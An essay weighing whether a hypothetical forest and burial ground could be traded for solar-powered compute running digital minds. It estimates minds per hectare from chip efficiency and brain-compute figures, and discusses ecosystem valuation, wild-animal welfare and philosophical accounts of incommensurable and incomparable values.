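# Pricing Earth's biosphere against compute: incommensurable values and taboo trade-offs

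## What is being traded, and the terms needed to judge it

Pricing Earth's biosphere against compute means saying how much computing capacity would make up for the loss of a given amount of living nature. The biosphere is Earth's living things and the ecosystems they form. Compute is computing capacity, measured in operations per second, together with the hardware and energy it needs. The two can compete for land and sunlight, since a square kilometre of forest could instead hold server halls and the solar panels that power them. The same land often contains heritage, meaning places, objects and landscapes that people value for their human history or sacred meaning.

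So far, people have fought over such land in terms of jobs, water, electricity bills and the view. But if some of the computers run digital minds (minds on computer hardware), and some of those minds have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them, then anyone defending the forest is weighing it against good lives as well as cheaper software. Nobody has settled whether any digital mind has welfare or ever will have it.

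### Covering the world in data centres

Industry figures already talk about compute on this scale, though not for the sake of digital minds. In July 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the comedian Theo Von that he guessed "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time" (This Past Weekend, *#599*, 2025). The two had been remarking that the planet looks like a computer's motherboard from the air. Altman immediately added that people might instead put the data centres in space or build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures much of its energy. Later in the conversation he said he expected "tiling data centers on Earth" in the short term, and he left the long term open.

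Grist, an environmental news outlet, quoted the remark as a claim that the expansion is inevitable, and objected that the growth results from very rich companies choosing to invest very large sums. The objection is a good one, although Altman was offering a guess. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects no space-based data centers this decade* reports that he later called orbital data centres "ridiculous" for the time being, because of launch costs and the difficulty of repairs, which makes the escape into space look remote.

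The remaining item being traded is land. Infobae's *Sam Altman responde a las protestas por la IA* (2026) reports that Altman suggested in an interview with Time that the United States is large enough to offer sites with few people and little existing use. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he described self-replicating data centres, to be built by AI-controlled robots, as "within grasp". In November, an agency report published as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers* (2026) quoted him sympathising with communities that do not want a data centre, then adding: "we have a giant country. We have a lot of space." Many of those communities are resisting, and by July 2026 local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on data-centre development in 38 states, according to Fortune (2026).

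This evidence shows a preference for building where few people live, and much of the life in those places is nonhuman. It does not show that anyone plans to build over the whole planet.

### The forest case

One imagined case is enough for the whole discussion. A forest of 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lebanon, contains an old burial ground. Someone could clear the forest, cover the land with solar panels and use the power for compute that runs digital minds. If these minds have welfare and their lives are good, should the forest be cleared?

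A person might think that planting or protecting another forest elsewhere could at least partly make up for losing this one. It is much harder to think that about the burial ground, because graves matter for who is buried in them and who remembers those people. A rule for exchanging forest for compute may therefore work tolerably for the trees but not for the graves.

### Why digital minds might make more of the land

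The case for clearing the forest depends on a claim about efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could gain far more well-being from a unit of resources than humans can. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined such beings as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. He called them utility monsters. Because they gain more from any sacrifice than others lose, utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone else should be sacrificed to them. Shulman and Bostrom find the name potentially offensive and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways a digital mind might become one, any of which would be enough. The most relevant to land and power are cost of living, subjective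 speed and copying.

The simplest difference is in the cost of living. A human needs food, housing, transport and medicine. A digital mind needs hardware and electricity, and could have virtual equivalents of much of the rest. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for such a mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one.

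This is a forecast, and the efficiency of present computers is some reason for caution. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which Techzine calls incredibly efficient compared with digital workloads. But keeping a person alive, housed and moving about takes far more power than that, so computers could be less energy-efficient than the brain and still support a life using less energy.

The argument from subjective speed starts from the fact that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could, given enough hardware, think at least thousands of times faster than humans do. A mind running a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and they hold that experienced time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life contains. The extra speed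 requires more hardware, roughly in proportion at first and at a rising cost as speeds approach the limits of the technology.

Anyone with spare hardware can also copy software exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow as fast as factories make computers. Shulman and Bostrom worry that in a welfare state, the new minds' claims to payments would become "effectively insatiable". Land is not their example, but if the same worry applies to it, the 10,000 square kilometres would probably be only the first area traded, because there would always be more minds who could use the next forest. However, an exact copy may be a further instance of the same person rather than a new one, in which case a million identical copies might count for less than a million lives.

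Multiplying these advantages together would often count the same gain twice. If running a mind a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the hardware, it yields no more subjective years per server than running a thousand copies at ordinary speed. The advantage per square kilometre comes from how few resources the hardware needs to support one subjective year. Speed and copying are two ways to use that advantage, but speed gives more life to an existing mind, whereas copying may create new minds.

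### What the argument takes for granted

Shulman and Bostrom assume, without trying to prove it, that AI of the right design could be conscious. They also point out that some philosophers grant moral status to agents that lack consciousness. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a machine with preferences might qualify for moral status whether or not it feels anything.

Moral status means that a being's interests count for their own sake. The argument depends on digital minds having a moral status at least equal to a human's, but not on the more disputed idea that their status could be higher. In support of equality, Shulman and Bostrom cite a principle of substrate non-discrimination: two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. The principle is clearly persuasive for an exact emulation of a human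 brain. It gives much less guidance about a mind built differently, and Shulman and Bostrom warn against applying it carelessly to such minds.

If the minds do not exist yet, clearing the forest would create minds rather than rescue them, so the case for clearing it also assumes that there is a moral reason to create happy minds. Some philosophers think morality concerns "making people happy, not making happy people", in Jan Narveson's slogan, and a strict version of that view gives no reason to clear the forest for the sake of new minds. Shulman and Bostrom answer that the strict version would also remove any moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people would not accept. Weaker versions avoid this objection and could give existing beings extra weight without disregarding future ones.

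Shulman and Bostrom compare digital minds chiefly with humans and don't extend the comparison to forests in any detail. They do observe that if small minds turn out to be the most efficient way to produce welfare, insects may already far exceed humanity in their combined capacity for it. A forest would still be hard to defend on welfare grounds, because on the same supposition vast numbers of tiny digital minds would produce more welfare than its insects.

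They favour a compromise over handing everything to super-beneficiaries, and illustrate it with a split in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They think humans could still do splendidly, because digital minds would make total wealth many orders of magnitude greater than it is now. The illustration does not transfer well to a single planet's surface. 0.01% of Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, one and a half times the area of the forest above.

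### Units, rankings and comparisons

Efficiency at producing welfare can decide between the biosphere and compute only if welfare is the right thing to measure and can be measured on a single scale. Philosophers have terms for disputing these assumptions, but use them somewhat inconsistently.

A constant exchange rate between compute and forest, so many units of compute for each hectare, needs a common unit for what each side gains or loses. Feet are such a unit for length, so we can say that a two-foot stick is a foot longer than a one-foot stick. A market price for the land does not prove that such a unit of value exists. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts that Aristotle denied that money measures all value but hinted that it might be good enough for practical purposes.

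People can rank two things without a common unit of value. Someone may be quite sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but have no sensible way to say how much better. Likewise, a person can be right that a forest is better than a data centre even if no number of data centres would equal it in value.

Incomparability goes further. Two things are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them: neither is better, they are not equal, and they are not "on a par", a fourth relation proposed by Ruth Chang. The usual example, from Joseph Raz, is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Raz took such careers to be incomparable, but they may instead be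 on a par in Chang's sense, so the example shows what incomparability would look like without proving that it exists.

All of these comparisons must be made in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. One job may clearly be better than another for financial security, while the two have no clear ranking for the sense of purpose they give. On this view, "the forest is worth more than the compute" is incomplete until it specifies in what respect. Compute performs more operations per second and the forest shelters more species, but neither fact is of much interest. The dispute is about welfare, and about what is best all things considered, which may include more than welfare.

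From here on, "incommensurable" means only "lacking a common unit." Chang recommends this meaning after finding six uses of the word in the theory of value. Raz and Elizabeth Anderson use it for what this report calls incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it when neither of two things is better and they are not equally good, though some other relation might hold between them. James Griffin applied it to cases where any amount of one good outranks any amount of another, even if both can be measured exactly. Calling the forest incommensurable with compute, in the sense used here, does not imply that the forest is worth more or that nobody may trade it.

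### The two questions

A sacred value is one that a community believes should not be compared with or traded for ordinary goods. In the forest case, the burial ground is the most likely example, although some people would also call the forest sacred. Human priority means giving human interests more weight than the equal interests of other beings because those interests are human.

In these terms, the disagreement is about whether Earth and compute can be valued on one scale, and whether refusing to do so tacitly favours humans. The second question deserves to be taken seriously because people have cleared many forests for farms and towns, and a rule against trading away nature that appears only when digital minds would benefit needs some explanation.

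Whether someone would trade the forest at all doesn't determine whether they favour humans. Someone might refuse to trade it for anything, even a new city for humans, and so favour nobody. Someone else might accept a price in principle but count every human interest twice when working it out.

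## How a price of Earth in compute would be worked out

The usual argument for pricing the forest is that somebody is going to decide about the land anyway. A government can keep the forest and the graves, or clear them to run digital minds that would otherwise never run. Suppose a cleared hectare could run 200 minds. A government that keeps the hectare seems to value it at least as much as 200 running minds, and a government that clears it seems to value it no more than that, even if no official has ever written the number down.

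A government that never writes down a price for forest can still imply one through its decisions, and the implied prices can be inconsistent. For example, two equally rich forests might differ in sunlight, so that a cleared hectare would run 200 minds in the sunny one and 100 in the cloudy one. The government protects the sunny forest and is clearing the cloudy one. If it cleared one hectare of the sunny forest and spared two of the cloudy one, it could run just as many minds and keep an extra hectare of trees. Nobody who cares about either forests or minds has a reason to prefer the original plan. Governments make the same mistake with human lives. *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (Tengs and Graham, 1996) compared 185 American safety measures and estimated that moving the same money to the more cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a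 year.

This is a good argument for treating similar forests alike, but a weaker one for thinking that every forest can be traded for some number of minds. Someone who wouldn't give up any hectare for any number of minds is also consistent, as is someone who would trade the pines but never the burial ground. Someone who thinks the forest and the minds are incomparable will deny that keeping the forest reveals an exchange rate between them. Even these people may want to know what they are giving up, which can be calculated.

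### What the forest would yield

Ground in a fairly sunny place receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons. If solar panels cover half the ground and turn 20% of the light into electricity, the site yields 20 watts per square metre, or 200 gigawatts from 10,000 square kilometres. That is about four times the average power used by the world's data centres in 2024.

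Let each joule of energy buy 10^12 operations, and let a humanlike mind need 10^15 operations per second. Then the number of minds is

10^10 m² × 200 W/m² × 0.5 × 0.2 × 10^12 operations per joule ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 2 × 10^8.

The cleared forest would run 200 million minds, or 200 per hectare, each drawing one kilowatt and taking up 50 square metres. It would run 2 million if each mind needed 10^17 operations per second, and 20 billion if each needed 10^13.

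These figures are yields, meaning the number of minds a hectare can run. An exchange rate would be the number of minds that make up for losing a hectare, and it could be higher or lower than the yield.

The assumed solar output is somewhat high. In *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (2022), Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger report annual output per acre for large American solar farms that works out to 11 to 13 watts per square metre. At that density, solar farms on the forest's land would power about 110 to 130 million minds, so the assumption overstates the number by less than a factor of two.

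The figure for chips is fairly reliable. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists peak speed and power draw for recent Nvidia chips. Dividing speed by power gives 2.9 × 10^12 operations per joule for the H100 and 4.5 × 10^12 for the newer B200, both for 16-bit numbers. Chips rarely reach their peak, and data centres also use power for cooling and moving data, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), which applies the same method to whole civilisations, uses 10^12 operations per joule for real workloads in 2026.

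The precision of the arithmetic matters more. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 peaks at 1.8 × 10^13 operations per joule on Shiller's figures and about twice that on Sharma's. El Capitan, a supercomputer that Sharma rates on 64-bit arithmetic, performs 5.9 × 10^10 operations per joule. With hardware like that, the forest would run 12 million minds instead of 200 million. Nobody knows what precision a mind needs, and Shiller warns that an operation on a lower-precision number does less useful work, so operations at different precisions aren't really the same unit.

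The yield also changes from year to year. Shiller estimates that chips become around 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would multiply the minds per hectare by ten in about seven years, roughly the working life of a chip. Progress is not that smooth, though. Sharma points out that Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to the B200, is not strictly more efficient chip for chip, because it also draws more power.

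The figure of one kilowatt per mind also helps check the efficiency argument from the previous section. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of primary energy, or 2.5 kilowatts per person, so a one-kilowatt digital mind would use 2.5 times less power than an average person. Shulman and Bostrom's illustration uses a factor of 120, which would require a digital mind to run on about 20 watts, as a brain does. A digital mind running at 10^17 operations per second would draw 100 kilowatts, as much as 40 people use. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written for Arb Research, objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that keeping a digital mind going will be cheaper than keeping a human alive. The objection is fair for today's hardware, but hardware fifty times better would answer it, if engineers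 can build it.

### How many operations make a mind

The figure of 10^15 and the range around it come from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which estimates how much computing would reproduce the brain's abilities. A machine might have those abilities without any welfare, or have welfare with far fewer abilities, so his number is a stand-in for the one the forest case needs.

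Later estimates fall on both sides of Carlsmith's. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies the number of synapses by neurons' average firing rate, about 0.7 times a second, and counts each signal across a synapse as one operation. Sharma uses a central value of 10^16, with a tenfold margin either way, as a yardstick for compute and does not claim that this much compute would be a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses a brain model that needs up to several thousand times Carlsmith's figure.

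*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful copy of a brain must include. It cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second from a 2008 roadmap. The report's own simplified models of neurons and synapses put a human brain within reach of a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Those models leave out the long-term synaptic changes needed to form new memories, so the emulated minds could not form any.

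Shiller also offers smaller units. Much of the brain runs the body and processes the senses, so the part needed for having a mind might take only 10^14 operations a second. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10^12 to produce 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second. Shiller doesn't think present models strongly qualify as minds, but suspects they lack the right design and training more than size.

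The right-hand column below divides the forest's 2 × 10^23 operations per second by each figure.

| What counts as one mind | Operations per second | Minds in the forest case |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model (Shiller) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 140 billion |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 20 billion |
| "Cognitive" part of a brain (Shiller) | 10^14 | 2 billion |
| Synapses times firing rate (Olin-Ammentorp) | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 290 million to 2.9 billion |
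| Carlsmith, preferred | 10^15 | 200 million |
| Central value (Sharma) | 10^16 | 20 million |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 2 million |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18 | 32,000 to 2.3 million |
| A whole Colossus-class cluster (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 10^20 | 2,000 |
| Top of the 2008 range | 10^30 | none |

On the last row, panels over the entire surface of the Earth could not run a single mind.

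Counting operations may also overstate how many minds the forest site could run, for another reason. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times what the largest of 170 AI chips can hold. If every mind needed its own fast memory of that size, and each chip drew about a kilowatt, the site could run between 100,000 and a million minds, however fast the chips were. Data centres get round the memory shortage today by batching, which means loading a model's parameters once and using them to serve many users together. Digital minds could share memory in the same way if most of what they stored was identical. But then the minds that needed the least memory each would be near-copies of one another, and near-copies may count as fewer lives.

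The number of minds also doesn't measure the amount of welfare. Tiny minds would yield the most welfare only if welfare grows more slowly than compute use as minds get larger. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if it grows faster, a few giant minds would do better. They think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds yielded the most welfare per unit of compute. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises doubts about whether one conscious being's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's. If it can't, tiny minds would yield far more welfare from the same compute, and the price of a hectare would depend on how small a mind can be and still feel anything.

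### All the sunlight Earth receives

The same method works for the whole planet. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 of the 3.8 × 10^26 watts the Sun emits, or one part in 2.2 billion. If all the intercepted sunlight were converted to electricity, it could run 170 trillion minds at one kilowatt each. Using the same panels and spacing as in the forest example lowers the figure to 17 trillion, and allowing for sunlight the atmosphere reflects and absorbs lowers it to about 10 trillion. People could not live under the panels, but even the lowest estimate is more than a thousand times the present human population.

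So leaving Earth alone would mean giving up one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, enough to power 170 trillion minds. The share looks tiny because, on the same assumptions, the Sun could power 3.8 × 10^23 minds. But for a theory that adds up welfare, the number of minds matters rather than the share, because a good life adds the same amount however many others there are.

Earth's share of the Sun's light, about one part in two billion, matters when the rest of that light is also at stake. Someone who counted only minds should give up every mind on Earth for any improvement of more than one in two billion in the chance of capturing the rest. If sparing Earth made a peaceful expansion into space even slightly likelier, sparing it would be worthwhile on purely utilitarian grounds. But if nobody can build in space, Earth's sunlight is all that is available, and sparing the biosphere would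 mean giving up a much larger share of the possible compute.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, they say, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as desirable as giving humans everything. If nobody knows which side would otherwise get everything, both have reason to agree to the compromise beforehand.

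They don't apply the division to sunlight, but a 0.01% share of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times all the light Earth intercepts. Humans could keep the whole planet, including its forests and graves, and have nearly all of their share left over. The same percentage of Earth's land would save very little, so the compromise protects the biosphere only if the compute can go somewhere else.

The two percentages also rest on different grounds. The 99.99% is simple proportion, though a strict utilitarian could reply that the missing 0.01% of the Sun comes to 38 million trillion minds. The 90% needs an argument, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* notes that the paper never gives one. Presumably, a very rich person gains little from more wealth. That is plausible for houses and food, but a person whose ancestors' graves are under the server halls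 will not be 90% satisfied by being very rich. The human share would therefore have to include particular places as well as an amount of resources.

### What economists would do

Economists have priced nature in money for decades, and anyone pricing the forest would probably start with their methods. They distinguish marginal value, which is the value of having a little more or less of something, from total value, which is the value of having it rather than none of it. A litre of tap water costs almost nothing, although nobody can live without water. Similarly, the first hectare taken from a large forest has a low marginal value.

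A fixed exchange rate between biosphere and compute is awkward because the price of a hectare ought to rise as more land is cleared. Twice the land can run about twice as many minds, but each hectare lost leaves the remaining ones scarcer and the species in them closer to extinction. A planner who kept the price fixed could clear the whole biosphere through a series of trades that each seemed reasonable.

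The best-known attempt to estimate the total value of the world's ecosystem services is *The Value of the World's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital* (1997), by Robert Costanza and colleagues. They collected existing estimates of the value of what a hectare of each kind of ecosystem provides, such as flood control, pollination and recreation, and multiplied them by the area of each kind. Their total was between 16 and 54 trillion dollars a year, with an average of 33 trillion, when the gross national product of the whole world was about 18 trillion. In *Changes in the Global Value of Ecosystem Services* (2014), Costanza and colleagues revised the total to 125 trillion dollars for 2011. The total rose because they used higher estimates per hectare, even though they estimated that changes in land use since 1997 had reduced the value of these services by at least 4 trillion dollars a year.

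Their 1997 estimate of the average value of forests was 969 dollars per hectare per year. A hectare could run 200 minds, so that is about 5 dollars per mind per year, or 19 dollars using the revised figure of 3,800 dollars per hectare. Electricity for a one-kilowatt mind would cost roughly 1,750 dollars a year at the average price Shiller uses. Paying the forest's full estimated value would therefore add only about 1 percent to a developer's electricity costs, even at the revised figure.

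Michael Toman (1998), in *Why Not to Calculate the Value of the World's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital*, objected to the total itself, calling the 33 trillion "a serious underestimate of infinity". In economics, a value has to be the value of a definite change, and no sum could compensate humans for the loss of all ecosystems because they would not survive it. Costanza and colleagues had conceded that the total is in one sense infinite, and offered their sum to show that the services are too large to ignore. It served that purpose, but it is useless as a price for selling the planet.

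Toman was writing about people, and his objection would have to be changed to apply to digital minds, which need no food, air or pollinators. If machines could maintain their own hardware, digital minds might not depend on the biosphere at all. The infinite value is the biosphere's value to creatures that need an ecosystem to live. These include humans and every wild animal, but not the digital minds whose welfare is also at issue here.

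For smaller changes, economists often use surveys to ask how much people would pay to save a forest, or how much they would accept to let it go. For ordinary goods, the two amounts should be close. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that across 45 studies, the amount people would accept averaged about seven times the amount they would pay, with larger gaps for goods that aren't sold in shops. Part of the gap may be confusion or bargaining. But *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991) showed that perfectly rational people can give very different answers when a good has no close substitute, because what they can pay is limited by what they own, while what they would accept may have no limit. This applies more to the burial ground, which has no substitute, than to the forest, which a replanted wood could partly replace.

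Which question to ask depends on who has a right to the forest, and a survey cannot settle that. If the forest belongs to the people who live by it, the developer must ask what they would accept to let it be cleared. If the developer may clear it by default, those people must say what they would pay to prevent the clearing.

Some respondents refuse both questions. They write zero even though they care about the forest, name an absurd sum, or say that the forest is not for sale. Economists call these protest answers, try to identify them with follow-up questions, and usually drop them from the average. This is reasonable, because a protest zero doesn't mean that the forest is worth nothing to the person. But the average then covers only people who were willing to name a price. A developer who called it the public's price would be leaving out the people who denied that the forest has one.

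Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A digital mind with no money has no willingness to pay, however much it would gain from existing, and a mind that doesn't exist yet can't answer a survey. Rich digital minds, however, could outbid everyone else. Money would be a poor measure of the claims of all these minds, so anyone who takes their welfare seriously will want to count it directly.

Official practice is more modest than Costanza's total. In 2021 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a framework called *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting: Ecosystem Accounting*. It gives international standing to accounts of the size and condition of a country's ecosystems, and a lesser standing, as principles and recommendations, to its chapters on money. It values a service at what it would sell for in a market, which leaves out anything more that people would have paid. English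 planning law makes some trades in "biodiversity units" instead of money, scoring habitats by size, type and condition. Since 2024 it has required large developments to leave habitats at least 10% better off by this measure. Ancient woodland is excluded from the ordinary calculation because the rules class it as irreplaceable.

### A price below zero

Suppose the planner counts only welfare, not money. The forest's value is then the welfare of everything that lives in it, plus its effect on the welfare of creatures elsewhere. *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Brian Tomasik, 2015) and *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (Oscar Horta, 2010) argue that this total is probably negative, though most people assume it is large and positive.

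Their main argument is about reproduction. Many animals have far more young than can survive. A female cod may lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only two offspring per pair, on average, live long enough to replace their parents. The rest starve, freeze or get eaten, most of them very early. Frogs and insects in the forest follow the same pattern, with fewer young. If these young can suffer when they die, then for each animal that lives to breed, a great many others experience little besides a bad death. On a welfare-only scale, the forest would then have a negative price, and the planner should want it gone even if the compute that replaced it were worthless.

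There are good replies to the reproductive argument. Many of the young die as eggs or embryos, before they can feel anything, and a life of a few minutes can't contain much suffering. Yew-Kwang Ng supported the pessimistic view with an evolutionary model in 1995, but in *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the model, and the corrected version leaves open whether suffering outweighs enjoyment. Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that pessimists dwell on deaths and neglect what animals may enjoy before then, such as exploring, playing and eating. Nobody can currently measure the balance. The reproductive argument is strong enough to make a confident positive estimate of wild animals' net welfare look naive, but I don't think it is strong enough to justify clearing a forest.

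Horta concludes that people should help wild animals where they can, which doesn't require destroying their habitats. Tomasik has warned that computers could come to host suffering on a far larger scale than nature does, so his view of forests doesn't automatically favor replacing them with data centers.

Other readers will take the negative price as evidence against the scale. They will say that if adding up welfare implies that we should replace a healthy forest with a car park, then a forest must matter for something besides the welfare in it. They can argue this, but then they can no longer defend the forest by pointing to how well its animals live.

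### Measurements and judgements

The physical inputs are the best known. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output to four figures, and solar farms meter the power they produce. Chip speeds are also measured, though mostly by the manufacturers, and they vary by a factor of a hundred or more depending on the numerical precision used.

The number of operations per mind can only be partly measured. Neuroscientists can count synapses and record how often neurons fire, but we also need a view about consciousness and welfare to decide which of those events a computer must reproduce before there is someone whose life can go well. Carlsmith's range alone spans a factor of ten thousand.

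The remaining inputs are value judgements, such as whether it is good to create a happy mind, whether small minds count for less, who has the right to the land, whether a frog's short life counts at all, and whether anything matters besides welfare. Changing one of these can move the price of the hectare from a few dollars per mind to no finite price or a negative one, and better chips would not reverse that change.

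## Four different things a refusal to price can mean

Suppose an official reads these calculations and replies that nobody can put a price on the forest. She might mean that forests and minds share no unit of value, or that neither is better than the other. She might also mean that the forest outranks any number of minds, or that nobody may make the trade, whichever side is worth more.

Which claim she means affects whether she could consistently clear the forest. She could if she only denies that there is a common unit, but if she thinks the forest outranks any number of minds, she couldn't clear it even for all the minds the Sun could power. She may not know which she means until someone asks, and each claim has a question that would reveal it.

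### There is no common unit

People who rank things without a common unit can still say one is much better than another. Achieving a lifetime's goal does a lot more for someone's life than a gourmet meal does, but, as Chang argues in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, it is hard to believe that the goal does 6.4 times as much. Similarly, the official could think the whole forest far better than a server hall holding a hundred minds, and 200 million minds far better than one hectare of pines.

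She could even have a price. Suppose she would keep a hectare of pines if clearing it made it possible to run 200 minds, but would clear it for 20,000. If she can rank every offer in between, her answer must change somewhere, and a developer could call that number the price of the hectare. People sell bicycles this way without measuring what a bicycle is worth to them. But she lacks a unit that would let anyone apply the number to the next hectare or add the losses together.

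Planners have trouble adding and multiplying values that have no common unit. Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that cost-benefit analysis is at best a crude guide in such cases. She was more lenient in her earlier *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, where she thought cost-benefit analysts could probably do without precise measurement as long as they could compare the options.

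One argument against a common unit is that things deserving different attitudes can't have values that differ only in amount. Awe, for example, is a fitting response to a friendship but not to a toaster. The same could be said of a forest and a server rack, but the official is weighing the forest against minds, which also deserve respect if they have welfare. The argument is also weak in general, because things that share a measure can still deserve different attitudes. A murder and a heart attack can take the same number of years of life, although only the murder calls for anger.

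We can test whether this is all she means by asking whether she would clear one hectare of pines for a billion good lives. If she says yes but can't say how much better that would be, she accepts trading one for the other and denies only that they can be measured in a common unit.

### There is no ranking

The claim that neither option is better needs more defence, because a person who can't choose may simply be looking at a tie. The small-improvement argument, which Raz used for the legal and musical careers, tries to rule that out. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection they edited, consider it the most influential argument in the field. Applied to the forest, it has three premises:

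1. Keeping the forest is not better than running 200 million minds, and running 200 million minds is not better than keeping the forest.
2. Running 200,000,001 minds is better than running 200 million.
3. Running 200,000,001 minds is not better than keeping the forest.

If the forest and the 200 million minds were equally good, anything better than the minds would also be better than the forest, just as anyone taller than one of two equally tall people is taller than the other. Adding one mind makes the offer better (premise 2), but still not better than the forest (premise 3). So the forest and the original 200 million minds are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

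Someone who sees no value in creating happy minds will reject premise 2, but they can use a different improvement, such as giving each of the same 200 million minds one more good afternoon.

Premise 3 is attractive because one mind in 200 million is such a small improvement, but people could easily miss a real difference of that size. A larger improvement is therefore a better test. If the official is still torn when the offer rises to 400 million minds, the original options can't have been tied or nearly tied.

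Forests and minds can sometimes be ranked. The official surely thinks the forest is better than one extra mind, and Chang argues that an outstanding example of one value can usually be compared with a feeble example of another. The claim that they can't be ranked is therefore plausible only for a range of offers, perhaps from a few million minds to several billion, with clear answers above and below that range.

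Inside the band, clearing the forest would be neither better nor worse than keeping it, so the absence of a ranking doesn't favour the forest. An official who rejects every offer in the band on the grounds that the two sides can't be ranked has not yet given a reason for her choice.

We can ask her whether one more mind, or a million more, would settle the matter. If she says that neither side is better and that the extra minds would change nothing, she is claiming that the two sides have no ranking.

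### Why the extra mind might settle nothing

Philosophers disagree about what such an answer reveals. The most mundane explanation is ignorance. In the forest case, on Carlsmith's range, the cleared land might run 2 million minds or 20 billion, and adding one more mind will not change the answer of someone who doesn't know which.

To rule out ignorance of the facts, the official has to imagine knowing how many minds there would be, how well their lives would go and what would die with the forest. If she is still torn, any remaining ignorance must be about value itself. Perhaps the minds begin to outweigh the forest at exactly 73,412,906, and nobody will ever find this out. That is hard to refute, but it is also hard to see what would make it true.

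John Broome's explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Broome thinks "better" has similar borderline cases. He uses a standard theory on which a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On one sharpening of "better", clearing the forest might become better at 50 million minds, and on another at 5 billion. An offer of 200 million minds is then better than the forest on some sharpenings and worse on others. Adding one mind would almost never change that, so the official remains undecided even though the two options can be ranked on every sharpening.

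Broome once thought he could prove that the vagueness of "better" rules out offers that definitely can't be ranked against the forest. Suppose there were a band of such offers, presumably with blurred edges. Near its upper edge there would be an offer of minds such that the forest is definitely not better than the minds, but it is unclear whether the minds are better than the forest. Broome thought this advantage should be enough to make the minds definitely better. His "collapsing principle" generalises this: if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The principle contradicts the assumption that the case was unclear, so the band can't have blurred edges. Since "better" is obviously vague, Broome concluded that there is no such band.

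Luke Elson found a counterexample. Imagine a tourist who prefers any large country to any country that is not large and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline, so it is indeterminate whether France is a better destination than Ireland. Ireland is definitely not better than France, so the principle makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China makes France definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

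In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts the counterexample. He replies that the tourist's preference is contrived, that the principle may hold in ordinary cases, and that the example contains no unrankable pair. He now relies more on an argument from gradation. As the offer rises from 10 million minds to a billion, it seems to get closer to being better than the forest. Vagueness explains this, because more and more sharpenings favour the minds. If every offer in that range were simply unrankable against the forest, 10 million and a billion minds would apparently stand in the same relation to it, which is odd. Broome admits that this argument is not conclusive and adds another, about people who refuse a good offer and later accept a worse one.

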